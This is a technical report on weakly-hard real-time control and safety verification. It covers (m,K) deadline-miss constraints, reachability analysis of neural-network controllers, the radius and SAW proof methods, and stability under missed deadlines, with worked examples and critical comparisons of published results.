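# Missed deadlines and neural controllers: weakly-hard design and reachability-based safety verification in autonomous systems

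## What makes late computation and neural controllers hard to guarantee?

Weakly-hard design and reachability analysis are two methods for proving that a computer-controlled machine stays safe even though part of its control is imperfect. In weakly-hard design, a control program may sometimes finish late, but the designer limits how often and proves that the machine stays safe under every pattern of lateness within that limit. Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the machine can reach from any permitted start under any permitted disturbance, then checks that the set contains no unsafe state. It can be used to study neural controllers, which are trained neural networks that turn a measurement of the machine's state into a command. Self-driving cars, drones and industrial robots need both methods because they run many programs on limited hardware and increasingly rely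 on neural networks for perception and control.

### One loop and two ways to fail

Every such machine contains a feedback loop. Sensors measure the state of the plant, which is the engineers' word for the physical system under control. A program, the controller, computes a command from the measurement, actuators such as motors or brakes carry it out, and after a fixed period of T seconds the cycle begins again. A plant with a single state is enough to show what a guarantee for such a loop looks like. Let x be its distance from where it should be, and suppose that this distance grows by a fifth in every period in which the controller does nothing:

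x[k+1] = 1.2·x[k] + u[k],

where k counts the periods and u is the command. With the rule u[k] = −0.7·x[k] the loop becomes x[k+1] = 0.5·x[k], and the distance halves every period, from any start and for all time. Two known numbers settle the matter.

The calculation assumes that a command arrives in every period. If none arrives and the actuator stays idle, the distance grows to 1.2x instead of shrinking to 0.5x. One missed command does little harm, since the next more than makes up for it, but a long run of misses lets the plant drift away. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes the same effect on real control boards, where many late computations only degrade performance, but too many, or too many in a row, can make the system so unstable that it can no longer be controlled.

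The calculation also needs a control rule simple enough to substitute into the equation. If a neural network replaces −0.7x, we can compute its command for any given x, but we cannot read from its parameters what it will do at untested states, and the loop no longer reduces to a single factor. Tests at neighbouring states give limited assurance. *Know the Unknowns* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) points to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer.

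Neural networks also make late computation more likely. Deeper networks tend to be more accurate but take longer to run, as Xu, Ganguli and colleagues note in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. When Zhu and colleagues wrote, common software frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch ran networks one after another without priorities, so an urgent computation could wait unpredictably long behind a trivial one. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) still describes verifying control loops with time delays and uncertain parameters as a bottleneck for learned control in vehicles, aircraft and medical devices.

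### Hard, soft and weakly-hard deadlines

A deadline is the latest time a run of the control task can finish for the actuators to still use its command. A run that finishes later misses the deadline. Under a hard deadline, no run may miss, and the designer has to prove this from an upper bound on every execution time. Under a soft deadline, any run may miss, and the designer can at best offer probabilities. A weakly-hard deadline allows misses but limits them, so the designer can still prove worst-case guarantees.

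Hard deadlines give the clearest guarantee, but they have become difficult to meet without wasting processor time. Xu and colleagues explain that caches, pipelines and layers of memory make execution times vary widely, often with a long tail of rare, very slow runs. A tight upper bound on such a distribution is hard to find, and a cautious one reserves processor time for events that almost never happen. Suppose a task nearly always takes 4 milliseconds but once in a million runs takes 13. A hard design with a period of 10 milliseconds is impossible on that processor, although the task leaves it idle more than half the time. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems*, by Wang, Liang and colleagues, reports the same problem in cars, where hard constraints lead to designs that are over-conservative or infeasible. A weakly-hard design also frees slack for other work. *REPOSE* (2026) uses it for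 security checks that would otherwise push control tasks past their deadlines.

There is less evidence on how often real systems miss deadlines than the literature suggests. Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026), in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, call misses an unavoidable reality and cite surveys of industrial practitioners as confirmation, but the two publications they cite report the same survey, which ran from December 2019 to April 2020. Of the 120 practitioners who started it, 97 finished, and three quarters of the systems they described had a safety-critical part. Only 15% of the 101 people who answered the question about deadline misses said that the most time-critical functions of their system must never miss a deadline. Another 45% said that these functions could miss some deadlines without a system failure, including 20% who put the tolerable rate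 above one in a hundred, and 35% did not know. When asked about consecutive misses, 34% said that their system could tolerate them, with answers ranging from one miss to more than ten.

The same respondents, who could choose several answers, also described what happens after a miss. The system reports the problem and carries on in 45% of cases, restarts tasks in 30%, reboots in 30% and does nothing in 10%. Only 7% said that misses never happen, fewer than half as many as said that they must not. These figures are good evidence that engineers expect misses and build systems to tolerate them, but weak evidence of how often misses occur, because the questions covered only what a system could tolerate and how it reacted. The organisers also recruited through their own contacts, and most respondents had some link to academic research.

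Automation World's *Robotics Developers Focus on AI Software to Address Performance, Study Finds* reports on a QNX survey of 1,000 robotics developers. Of these, 95% consider deterministic real-time behaviour essential, but 91% still rely on general-purpose operating systems, which ordinarily do not guarantee when a task will finish. QNX sells a real-time operating system, so it has an interest in the result, and the survey did not count missed deadlines.

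### The (m,K) constraint

The bound on misses usually takes the form of an (m,K) constraint, which allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive runs of the control task. The constraint (1,3), for example, allows at most one miss in any three consecutive runs, wherever those three begin. A limit on the average, such as one miss in three over a whole day, is weaker because it would permit a thousand misses in a row as long as two thousand on-time runs followed.

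H stands for a hit and M for a miss. Of the sixteen patterns of length four, six satisfy (1,3): HHHH, MHHH, HMHH, HHMH, HHHM and MHHM. HMHM fails because its last three runs contain two misses. Two misses are acceptable only with at least two hits between them.

A finite automaton (a device with a fixed number of internal states) can check the (1,3) constraint, which allows at most one miss in any three consecutive runs. It needs three states: the last run missed, the last run hit but the one before it missed, or both hit. The next run may miss only in the third state. Xu and colleagues use the general fact that a finite automaton can recognise exactly the sequences that an (m,K) constraint allows. A proof can couple the automaton to the equations of the plant instead of listing the patterns one by one. The number of patterns grows fast with their length. The (1,3) constraint allows 60 patterns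 of length ten, and a safe controller has to cope with all of them.

Notation differs between authors, and misreading it can loosen a constraint. Seidel and colleagues write AnyMiss(1,3) for the constraint written (1,3) in this report. Xu and colleagues count required hits instead, and write the same constraint as a 2 above a 3. Someone who took (1,3) for a count of hits would permit two misses in every three runs instead of one. Xu and colleagues also write ⟨m⟩ for a limit of m misses in a row with no limit on the total.

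The constraint can apply even when the software isn't slow, because Zhu and colleagues also count a run as a miss if a hardware fault corrupted it or the system skipped it on purpose.

### What the plant receives after a miss

A string of hits and misses can represent the full timing of a loop only if nothing else about the timing affects the plant. Control engineers ensure this with a convention called Logical Execution Time, in which the actuators apply each command at the start of the next period, however early its computation finishes. With a 10-millisecond period, a run that takes 2 milliseconds then has the same physical effect as one that takes 9. The drawback is that the command is always one period old. In the toy loop, the equation becomes x[k+1] = 1.2·x[k] − 0.7·x[k−1], and the distance swings back and forth while shrinking by about 16% a period, instead of halving each period.

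When the controller misses a deadline, the actuators still need an input. The hold strategy repeats the last applied command, and the zero strategy sends zero. Let h be 1 if the deadline is met and 0 if it is missed. The zero strategy then applies h times the new command, and the hold strategy applies h times the new command plus (1 − h) times the last applied command.

Seidel and colleagues point out that neither hold nor zero is better in general, and the toy loop shows why (without the one-period delay, to keep the arithmetic short). From x = 1, a hit sends a command of −0.7 and moves the plant to 0.5. If the next run misses, hold sends −0.7 again and moves the plant to −0.1, which is closer to its target than the 0.6 that zero gives. After a second miss, hold leaves the plant farther from its target than zero does, at −0.82 compared with 0.72. After a third, the values are −1.68 and 0.86.

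The operating system must also handle a computation that is unfinished at its deadline. Under kill, it aborts the late run and starts a new one. Under skip, it lets the late run finish and leaves out the next. Suppose the period is 10 milliseconds and a run that starts at time 0 needs 13. Kill aborts the run at 10 and starts another with a fresh measurement; if the new run finishes in time, its command takes effect at 20. Skip lets the old run finish at 13, and its command also takes effect at 20, but it is based on a measurement that is then 20 milliseconds old. If every run needs 13 milliseconds, kill never delivers a command, whereas skip delivers one every second period. Seidel and colleagues count the period in which such a late run finishes as a hit, which matters when comparing their constraints with those in other papers.

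Most of the theory assumes kill, where a late task is aborted and its command never arrives. The mathematics is the same as for a lost network packet, which control theorists had already worked out. According to Seidel and colleagues, however, common operating systems do not abort late tasks by themselves, programmers would have to add checks that take time when time is already short, and many controllers run to the end and then check whether they were late, which amounts to skip. A result proved for kill therefore does not automatically hold for the controller on the actual machine.

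In another variant, which Seidel and colleagues call queue, the next run waits and starts as soon as the late one finishes. Queue has done well in experiments, but its many possible outcomes make proofs harder. Zhu and colleagues add the option of deciding at the start of a period whether to run the task.

### Following all futures at once

A designer can solve for a system's future behavior when the control rule is linear and the timing is perfect, but with a neural controller or an unknown pattern of missed deadlines, the alternative is to follow all possible futures together. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) sets out the usual elements of the problem: a set of initial states, an unsafe set that does not overlap with it, a function that gives the next state from the current state and the command, and a network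 that gives the command from the state. The system is safe if no trajectory from an initial state enters the unsafe set. Simulation cannot test every initial state because there are normally infinitely many.

The reachable set at a given time consists of all states the system can be in, over all allowed starting states, perturbations and misses. Perturbations are disturbances or measurement errors with unknown values but a known maximum size. If the toy plant starts anywhere in [−1, 1], its reachable set after one period without a miss is [−0.5, 0.5]. If a miss is possible in that period and sets the command to zero, the set is [−1.2, 1.2].

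The exact set is generally too hard to compute for a neural controller, so the analyst computes an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. Suppose a network imitates the rule −0.7x, and its command provably stays within 0.1 of that rule while x lies in [−1, 1]. The next state is then within 0.1 of 0.5x, so it lies in [−0.6, 0.6]. A cruder analysis might retain only that the command lies between −0.8 and 0.8. Adding that range to 1.2x gives [−2, 2], because this method doesn't account for the network pushing left when the plant is on the right. Zhu and colleagues observed the same effect on a plant controlled by an actual network. When only bounds on the network's output were used, the computed set grew rapidly from step to step.

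If the unsafe set begins at a distance of 1.5, the set [−0.6, 0.6] proves that the next period is safe, because an over-approximation contains every state that can occur. The set [−2, 2] proves neither safety nor danger, because it extends beyond 1.5 but the states there come from the crude sum and no run of the machine reaches them. An over-approximation can therefore prove safety but never danger. Proving danger requires an actual run, with a specific starting state and sequence of perturbations and missed deadlines, that ends in the unsafe set.

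A guarantee for all time requires an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. With the imitating network, the interval [−1, 1] is invariant as long as every command arrives on time, because each state in it moves into [−0.6, 0.6]. If a deadline is missed and the command is zero, the interval is no longer invariant, since the state 1 moves to 1.2. Proofs of safety under misses must use a weaker property, such as a return to the starting set after K periods.

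The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can scale the difference between two inputs. For the rule −0.7x it is 0.7, so measurements that differ by 0.1 lead to commands that differ by 0.07. Engineers can use this constant to bound a network's commands at states they haven't tested. If the constant is 2 and the tested states are 0.1 apart, every state in between is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its command differs from the command at the nearest tested state by at most 0.1. With a constant of 200, that bound would be 10, and the same tests would be almost useless.

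### From message streams to a three-layer design

Limits on the number of missed deadlines were studied before they were applied to autonomous machines. Hamdaoui and Ramanathan (1995), in *A Dynamic Priority Assignment Technique for Streams with (m,k)-Firm Deadlines*, required at least m of any k consecutive items in a stream to meet their deadlines, which began the practice of counting hits. Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001) named the field in *Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems* and described constraints on hits or misses, either consecutive or in any order. Seidel and colleagues write that the car industry has since adopted the model in practice.

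Researchers long treated whether a scheduler could keep to a given bound and whether a controller stayed stable under it as separate questions. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues argued that designers should settle both together, and proposed a three-layer design. At the functional layer, designers establish which (m,K) constraints keep the machine safe, stable and accurate enough. At the software layer, they turn the functions into tasks and work out which constraints those tasks can meet. At the operating-system layer, the scheduler and the treatment of late runs must enforce the result. The constraint serves as a contract between the layers. If the functional layer requires (1,3), a scheduler that guarantees (1,5) is sufficient, because at most one miss in any five consecutive runs means at most one in any three. A scheduler that guarantees only (2,5) is not enough, since it allows two misses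 in a row.

The same paper also covers the verification of neural networks, which it treats as a second source of uncertainty in the same vehicle, but it does not combine this with weakly-hard design. The reachability analysis it describes for neural controllers does not include deadline misses, and its safety proofs for weakly-hard systems do not include a neural network in the loop.

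## How many missed deadlines can a control loop take and stay safe?

Before a designer can permit missed deadlines, an analysis has to show which (m,K) constraints keep the plant out of unsafe states. Seidel and colleagues observe that most existing methods check only that the controller still stabilises the plant. A stabilised plant can still pass through an unsafe state before it settles. Safety is hard to prove because the constraint limits how many deadlines are missed but does not fix which ones. The analyst also knows only that the measured states the controller acts on lie within a set. The proof has to cover infinitely many periods because the system has no fixed stopping time.

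Earlier methods dealt with linear plants, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and the command. In *Formal analysis of timing effects on closed-loop properties of control software*, Frehse, Hamann and colleagues (2015) described the plant, the controller and the timing as a network of hybrid automata, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. They used SpaceEx, a program that checks such automata, to analyse the control software of an electro-mechanical brake. In *Analyzing Real Time Linear Control Systems Using Software Verification*, Dugirala and Viswanathan (2015) proved safety over a bounded time. Their method, according to Zhu and colleagues, turns the control loop into a computer program and uses software verification techniques to check whether the program can reach a forbidden state.

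Huang, Li and Zhu believed that their 2019 paper, *Formal Verification of Weakly-Hard Systems*, gave the first safety proof for nonlinear plants that covers unlimited time. The proof's main step replaces the infinite-time problem with one that lasts K periods.

### Local safety and inductiveness

The proof needs a set of starting states that is locally safe and inductive. Local safety means that from any state in the set, and under any permitted pattern of hits and misses, the plant stays in the safe set for the next K periods. Inductiveness means that after those K periods the plant is back in the set it started from. The same argument then applies to each later block of K periods, so a calculation over K periods proves safety for all time.

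In the toy loop with a zero command after a miss, a hit halves the distance from the target and a miss multiplies it by 1.2. Suppose the unsafe states begin at a distance of 1.5 and the plant starts in [−1, 1]. Under the constraint (1,2), two consecutive runs can go HH, HM or MH. The plant never gets farther than 1.2 from its target, and every pattern leaves it within 0.6, which is inside the starting set, so it stays safe indefinitely. The loop is also safe under (2,3), because two misses in a row take the plant from 1 to 1.44 and a hit then brings it back to 0.72. Under (3,4), three misses could take it to 1.73, which is unsafe. If the plant starts within 0.86 of its target, the loop is safe under (3,4) too, because three misses take it no farther than 1.49 and the next hit brings it back to 0.74. The number of misses a loop can take therefore depends on how far from its target it starts.

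In all these cases, the plant may leave the starting set during the K periods as long as it returns by the end, so the set need not be invariant.

The proof divides time into consecutive blocks of K periods and checks each block separately, whereas an (m,K) constraint applies to every window of K consecutive runs. Each block is one of these windows, so any sequence that satisfies the constraint has at most m misses in each block. But a sequence can have at most m misses in each block and still violate the constraint. Huang and colleagues give the example of (1,2), where a block HM followed by a block MH puts two misses side by side. For (1,3), each block has four permitted patterns, so two consecutive blocks have sixteen. Three of these (HHMMHH, HHMHMH and HMHMHH) violate the constraint because they have two misses within three consecutive runs across the boundary. A proof that covers all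 sixteen also covers the thirteen that satisfy the constraint. Checking by block can therefore never make an unsafe system look safe, but the proof may fail for a safe system because of patterns that no correct scheduler would produce.

### Replacing the state with one radius

A real plant has several state variables, and computing its reachable set for every pattern of missed deadlines takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues track only one number, the radius r of a ball around the target state that contains every state the plant can be in. The safe set is also a ball, of radius d. The plant is locally safe if r never exceeds d during a block, and the ball is inductive if r is no larger at the end of the block than at the beginning.

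The calculation of how r changes relies on two assumptions. The first is that the loop is exponentially stable when it misses no deadlines, which means that after t seconds its distance from the target is at most α·e^(−λt) times the initial distance. Here λ is the rate of decay, and α, which is at least 1, allows the distance to increase temporarily at the start. The second is that the controller has a known Lipschitz constant L. The controller can be a neural network if that constant can be calculated.

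After n hits in a row, exponential stability gives

r_new = α·e^(−λnT)·r_start,

where r_start is the radius before the first of these hits. The factor α enters only once for the whole run of hits, which makes long runs of hits more valuable than the same number of isolated ones.

A miss under hold requires a comparison with the command that should have arrived. The plant receives a command computed from an older measurement, when the radius was r_old, while the correct one would have come from a state within the present radius r. Two points in these balls are at most r_old + r apart, so the two commands differ by at most L·(r_old + r). Let γ be the fastest rate at which one unit of command can move the plant. Over a period of T seconds, the wrong command then adds at most γ·L·(r_old + r)·T to the distance, and the new radius is

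r_new = α·e^(−λT)·r + γ·L·(r_old + r)·T.

During the period, the radius may be larger because the decay has not yet taken effect. It is at most α·r + γ·L·(r_old + r)·T, and local safety requires this bound to stay below d.

If the first run of a block misses, the held command comes from an earlier block, whose radii the calculation does not track. Huang and colleagues therefore set r_old to d, the radius of the whole safe set. The proof has already shown that the plant was safe in the earlier block, so this step is not circular, but it makes the worst-case assumption that the old measurement could have come from anywhere in the safe set.

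The derivation of the error term has a gap. It subtracts the plant's path under the old command from its path under the correct one, and assumes that the plant's own dynamics affect both equally even though the paths run through different states. The gap is harmless when the dynamics draw neighbouring states together, as in the example below. In another of the paper's examples, a steady difference in the command can carry the plant about 7% farther in one period than the error term allows. Other parts of the bound are loose enough that the published results for that example may still hold, but the formula needs a correction before it can count as a proof for plants whose dynamics don't draw neighbouring states together.

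For each pattern of hits and misses in a block, the method solves one linear program to find the largest starting radius that is locally safe and another to find the smallest that is inductive. The starting ball has to work for every pattern, so the method takes the smallest of the safe radii and the largest of the inductive ones. If the inductive radius is no larger than the safe one, the constraint is compatible with safety.

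The first command takes W seconds to compute, and until then the actuators apply zero. The final result is therefore the set of initial states from which the uncontrolled plant stays safe for W seconds and is inside the ball when the first command arrives.

*Convergence Rate Abstractions* uses a similar economy for stability.

*Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) uses a single bound on the state. This bound is multiplied by one factor each time the controller runs and by another each time it does not, and the loop is stable if the product of these factors shrinks geometrically.

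### A proof of (1,3), step by step

Huang and colleagues' first example is a plant with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + u₁ and dx₂/dt = −0.9x₂ + u₂,

with the commands u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₁ − x₂. The period T is 0.3 seconds and the safe radius d is 6. Without misses, the loop is exponentially stable with α = 1.1 and λ = 1.8. The controller's Lipschitz constant is about 1.618 and γ is 1, so the factor γ·L·T in the error term is about 0.485.

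Suppose that the first run of the block misses. Local safety requires

1.1r + 0.485·(6 + r) ≤ 6,

which gives r ≤ 1.947. A plant that starts at this radius has a bound of 5.11 at the end of the missed period. Two hits multiply the bound by 1.1·e^(−1.08), or about 0.374, and bring it down to 1.91. This is just inside the starting ball. If the miss comes second or third in the block, the final radius is smaller still, at 1.51 or 1.43, because the command on hold was then computed from a state inside the ball. The constraint (1,3) is therefore safe from every state within 1.947 of the target.

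After only one hit, the bound is still 3.27, so the same ball does not prove (1,2). No other ball does either, because the smallest inductive radius for the pattern MH is about 6.7, which is larger than the safe set.

The method cannot prove safety for any K if two misses in a row are allowed. Even if the plant starts at its target, the first miss raises the bound to 0.485 × 6, or 2.91, because the old command might have been computed from a state at the edge of the safe set. A second miss would be locally safe only if the bound were 1.947 or less. Later hits cannot help because the bound has already left the safe set.

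### The position of the misses

Huang and colleagues tested two extra rules, one that forbids consecutive misses within a block and one that requires the first run of each block to be on time. For the same plant, the table gives the smallest K their method could prove for each m, with the radius of the starting ball in brackets. They tried K up to 15.

| Misses per block (m) | Any pattern | No consecutive misses | First run on time | Both rules |
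|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (1.947) | 3 (1.947) | 3 (3.995) | 3 (3.995) |
| 2 | none | 7 (0.962) | 5 (2.500) | 5 (3.309) |
| 3 | none | 11 (0.352) | 8 (1.759) | 8 (2.741) |
| 4 | none | none | 10 (1.318) | 10 (2.270) |
| 5 | none | none | 12 (0.953) | 12 (1.880) |
| 6 | none | none | 15 (0.824) | 15 (1.557) |

An on-time first run helps because the analysis no longer has to assume that the old command came from a distance of 6. With one miss, it doubles the starting radius, and with five, it lets the controller miss 5 runs out of 12, compared with 1 in 3 when the misses may fall anywhere. However, the scheduler must track where each block begins and guarantee that the block's first run is on time, whereas an ordinary (m,K) constraint doesn't require any particular run to be on time.

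Once the method proves a constraint safe for some K, it also proves it safe for every larger K with the same m and radius. This is consistent with the constraint becoming stricter as K grows. Zhu and colleagues describe another method that uses such relations between constraints to test only those on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which avoids most of the checks.

The other three examples did much worse. The method found no K up to 15 for any of them unless the first run of each block was on time. With that rule it proved (1,8), (1,7) and (1,5), so between an eighth and a fifth of the runs may miss their deadlines. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to weaker exponential stability. For arbitrary patterns, though, there is a simpler reason in their own inequality, where the factor γ·L·T is about 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2 for these examples. An old command from the edge of the safe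 set could therefore move the bound past d by itself, whatever the value of K. A shorter period might prevent this, because the error term is proportional to T.

Most calculations took seconds. The longest, for m = 7 and K = 15, took about ten minutes on a desktop processor and required solving up to 12,870 linear programs. That count depends on m and K but not on the number of state variables, which is the main advantage of reducing the state to a radius.

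The method is cautious. In simulations of the first example, the plant moved quickly away from the boundary even under the worst pattern, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their approach "might be too conserved". The error term adds to the caution because it treats the old and new measurements as if they lay on opposite sides of the target, although successive states of a real plant are usually close together.

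### SAW: cells in place of a ball

*SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) is a tool that needs neither exponential stability nor a Lipschitz constant. Its developers had found that real systems often fail to meet these assumptions, and that α and λ are hard to determine even when they exist. Like the 2019 method, SAW looks for a set with local safety and inductiveness, but it builds the set out of small cells. When a deadline is missed, SAW assumes that the system aborts the late computation and applies zero control input, whereas the 2019 method assumes that it holds the last command.

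SAW divides the safe set into a grid. For each cell, it runs Flow* once for a hit and once for a miss. Flow* is a program that over-approximates reachable sets. If the reachable set touches an unsafe state, SAW marks that case unsafe. Otherwise, it draws an edge, labelled hit or miss, to every cell that the reachable set touches. The resulting graph covers everything that can happen in one period, and SAW reuses it for all later periods.

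The next step finds the locally safe cells by dynamic programming, which solves small problems once and reuses their solutions in larger ones. SAW works backwards from the end of a block. For each cell, each point in the block and each number of misses used so far, it stores the cells where the plant can be when the block ends. If any permitted hit or miss leads to an unsafe state, it stores nothing and treats the cell as unsafe at that point. In this step, SAW needs only the number of earlier misses, not their order, so for m = 7 and K = 15 it tracks eight possible counts instead of 16,384 patterns.

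SAW then removes the cells that break inductiveness. It first removes those that are not locally safe, then repeatedly removes any cell from which the plant could end a block in a removed cell, until no such cell is left. The remaining cells form the largest starting set that can be proved safe using the graph.

A grid of three cells illustrates this on the toy loop, with cells covering distances from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. Under (1,2), the outer cell fails because a miss takes part of it past 1.5. From the other two cells, the plant stays safe and ends the block in one of them, so SAW would prove [−1, 1] safe. The true limit is 1.25, from which a miss leads exactly to 1.5. Under (2,3), SAW cannot prove any region safe with this grid, although [−1, 1] is safe. A miss from the middle cell can lead to 1.2, so SAW treats the whole outer cell as reachable, and a second miss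 from its outer edge is unsafe. The inner cell is locally safe, but because SAW rounds every step up to whole cells, a hit and two misses appear to end in the outer cell, and the backward search removes the inner cell too. Smaller cells reduce this rounding.

The tool's first benchmark has 2,500 cells when each of its two axes is split into 50 divisions. In a sample run that Huang and colleagues print, the one-step graph has 19,354 edges, 1,908 cells are locally safe, and 1,622 remain after the backward search.

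### Six benchmarks and a fair comparison

SAW proved the desired starting set safe in all six benchmarks. Each safe or starting set is given as one interval per state variable, and ±3 means the interval from −3 to 3.

| Benchmark | State variables | Period (s) | (m,K) | Safe set | Starting set | Divisions per axis | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | (2,5) | ±3 | ±1 | 50 | 72.9 |
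| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | (1,10) | ±6 | ±6 | 30 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.6 | (2,10) | ±3 | −1 to 2; ±1 | 100 | 183.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | (2,100) | ±4 | ±4 | 30 | 80.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.6 | (1,5) | ±2 | −1.56 to 1.32 | 100 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.1 | (2,15) | ±5 | ±5 | 50 | 750.8 |

The radius method found a starting set only in benchmark 2, where its ball of radius 1.947 was much smaller than the required square. It does not apply to benchmarks 5 and 6, which lack the stability parameters it needs. Huang and colleagues conclude that SAW significantly outperforms the radius method.

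The comparison is uneven because the setups differ. Benchmark 1 has the same equations as an example from 2019, but its period is 0.2 seconds instead of 1 second, so each miss leaves the plant without a new command for a fifth as long. Its safe set is also larger. With the listed parameters, α = 1.8 and λ = 0.4, the radius method could not prove inductiveness over five of these periods even if every run were on time, because the bound on the distance grows by a factor of 1.2 over that one second. Benchmark 3 has the same period as its 2019 counterpart but a different plant equation, in which the command also acts on the first state variable. Benchmarks 2 and 4 keep both the equations and the periods, but SAW applies a zero command after a miss, while the earlier method holds the previous command.

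In benchmarks 2, 4 and 6, the starting set is the entire safe set. If a plant can miss a deadline in any safe state and still be safe one period later, it can miss every deadline and stay safe. Under the zero strategy, these plants would stay safe even if the controller never delivered a command. Their (m,K) constraints are therefore irrelevant, and SAW's success on them doesn't show how many misses a loop can tolerate.

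Benchmark 5 is a better test. Without a command, its plant follows dx/dt = 0.2x + 0.03x² and drifts away from the target. Solving this equation by hand shows that a single missed period takes the plant out of the safe set from any start below −1.58 or above 1.34. SAW proved that the interval from −1.56 to 1.32 is safe. Its grid cells are 0.04 wide, so no larger interval on that grid could be safe, and over-approximation excluded almost no safe starting states.

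Such precision depends on the time step and the grid. When Huang and colleagues increased the time step inside Flow* from 0.1 to 0.3 on this benchmark, the run took 1.8 seconds instead of 4.7 but produced no safe starting set. In benchmark 3, SAW could not verify the required set with 15 divisions per axis but did with 100. A failed run may therefore mean only that the grid or the time step was too coarse.

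The computation needed for a fine grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 50 divisions per axis, two variables give 2,500 cells, three give 125,000 and four give 6.25 million. Huang and colleagues give an upper bound for the dynamic programming that grows with the cube of the number of cells, so each added variable multiplies the bound by 125,000. Real runs need less computation than this because most cells lead to only a few others. In the sample run, each cell had on average fewer than eight of a possible 5,000 edges.

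Adapting SAW to the hold strategy would require even more computation. Under the zero strategy, the plant's current cell and whether the next deadline is met determine where the plant can go. Under hold, its path also depends on the last command, so the grid would need another axis for each component of the command. With 50 divisions per axis, a plant with two state variables and a one-component command would need 125,000 cells instead of 2,500.

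## Is a loop that is stable under missed deadlines also safe?

A control loop is stable if the plant always returns to its target eventually, and safe if the plant never enters the unsafe set on the way. The toy loop under (3,4) is stable, but unsafe from a distance of 1. Three misses and a hit multiply the distance by 1.2³ × 0.5, or about 0.86, and shorter runs of misses followed by a hit shrink it further. *Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties* (Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone that reaches its destination but may hit an obstacle on the way.

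Stability takes less computation to check than safety. For a linear loop, stability does not depend on the plant's initial state or on which states are unsafe.

### How two stable behaviours combine into an unstable one

In the toy loop, each period multiplies the distance by a single number. A plant with several state variables needs a matrix instead. The state must also include the pending command, because under Logical Execution Time a command takes effect one period after its measurement. If the plant and the controller are linear, a hit multiplies this combined state by one matrix, A_H, and a miss by another, A_M.

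When the same matrix applies in every period, the state shrinks to zero exactly if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, which are the matrix's own growth factors. Checking A_H and A_M separately is not enough, however, as a small example shows. Take the plant

x[k+1] = 0.8·x[k] + u[k],

with the command u[k+1] = −0.98·x[k] after a hit and zero after a miss. Written row by row, the matrices for the pair (x, u) are

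A_H = [0.8, 1; −0.98, 0] and A_M = [0.8, 1; 0, 0].

Their spectral radii are 0.99 and 0.8, so the plant settles if the controller meets every deadline and settles faster if it misses every one. But the plant diverges if the controller misses every third deadline, a pattern that satisfies (1,3). From x = 1 with no command waiting, the next three states are 0.8, −0.34 and −1.056. The waiting command is then zero again, so the cycle repeats and the distance from the target grows by 5.6% every three periods. The command computed at 0.8 arrives after the plant has crossed its target and pushes it farther away. The next command would have pushed it back, but the miss replaces that command with zero.

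### Testing every permitted order

The joint spectral radius extends the test to several matrices. It is the fastest average growth per multiplication in any long product of the matrices, and the loop is stable under every order if and only if it is below 1. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, applied it to a limit of n misses in a row, which is the same as the constraint (n, n+1). Every permitted sequence is a chain of blocks, each with up to n misses followed by a hit, and any block can follow any other. Under kill, the test therefore needs only the matrices A_H, A_H·A_M and so on up to A_H·A_Mⁿ. If the loop passes, it is also stable under (n,K) for every larger K, since increasing K only rules out sequences.

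No algorithm can decide in every case whether a joint spectral radius is below 1, so software computes a lower and an upper bound. An upper bound below 1 proves stability, and a lower bound above 1 proves that some permitted pattern of missed deadlines makes the loop unstable. If 1 lies between the bounds, the result is inconclusive.

Maggio and colleagues tested an unstable plant, similar to a Segway, with a period of 10 milliseconds, and a motor for electric power steering with a period of 10 microseconds. The table gives the number of consecutive misses for which they proved stability.

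| After a miss | Unstable plant | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, kill | 1 | any number |
| Zero, skip | 1 | 17 |
| Zero, queue | 1 | 1 |
| Hold, kill | 5 | 2 |
| Hold, skip | 2 | 1 |
| Hold, queue | 0 | 0 |

With kill, hold works better for the unstable plant and zero works better for the motor. The motor comes to rest by itself, so leaving it without a command does no harm, whereas the unstable plant drifts away. Skip can do worse than kill because the late command is based on an old measurement. After 18 misses in a row, that measurement is old enough to destabilise even the motor.

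The motor results are in some doubt because Hobbs and colleagues report that the printed controller gains appear to make the loop unstable. They designed a new controller for their own tests. A misprint is the most likely explanation, because the published upper bounds are below 1 and also cover the pattern with no misses. They could not be below 1 if the controller used in the calculation had been unstable.

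A limit on consecutive misses is a crude substitute for a constraint such as (2,6), which also forbids two pairs of misses close together. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) combine the automaton for the constraint with the matrices of the loop to build larger matrices whose product is zero for any forbidden pattern. The ordinary joint spectral radius of these larger matrices therefore depends only on the permitted patterns. They also prove that tightening a constraint never destabilises a stable loop.

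For a process-control plant with a period of half a second, Vreman and colleagues proved stability under (1,3), and therefore under (1,K) for every larger K, with all four combinations of hold or zero and kill or skip. They could prove stability under (1,2) only with skip. However, (1,2) allows different behaviour under skip and kill, because they count a period as a hit if a late run finishes in it. Under skip, every run may therefore be late, provided it finishes in the following period. Under kill, every second command may be lost.

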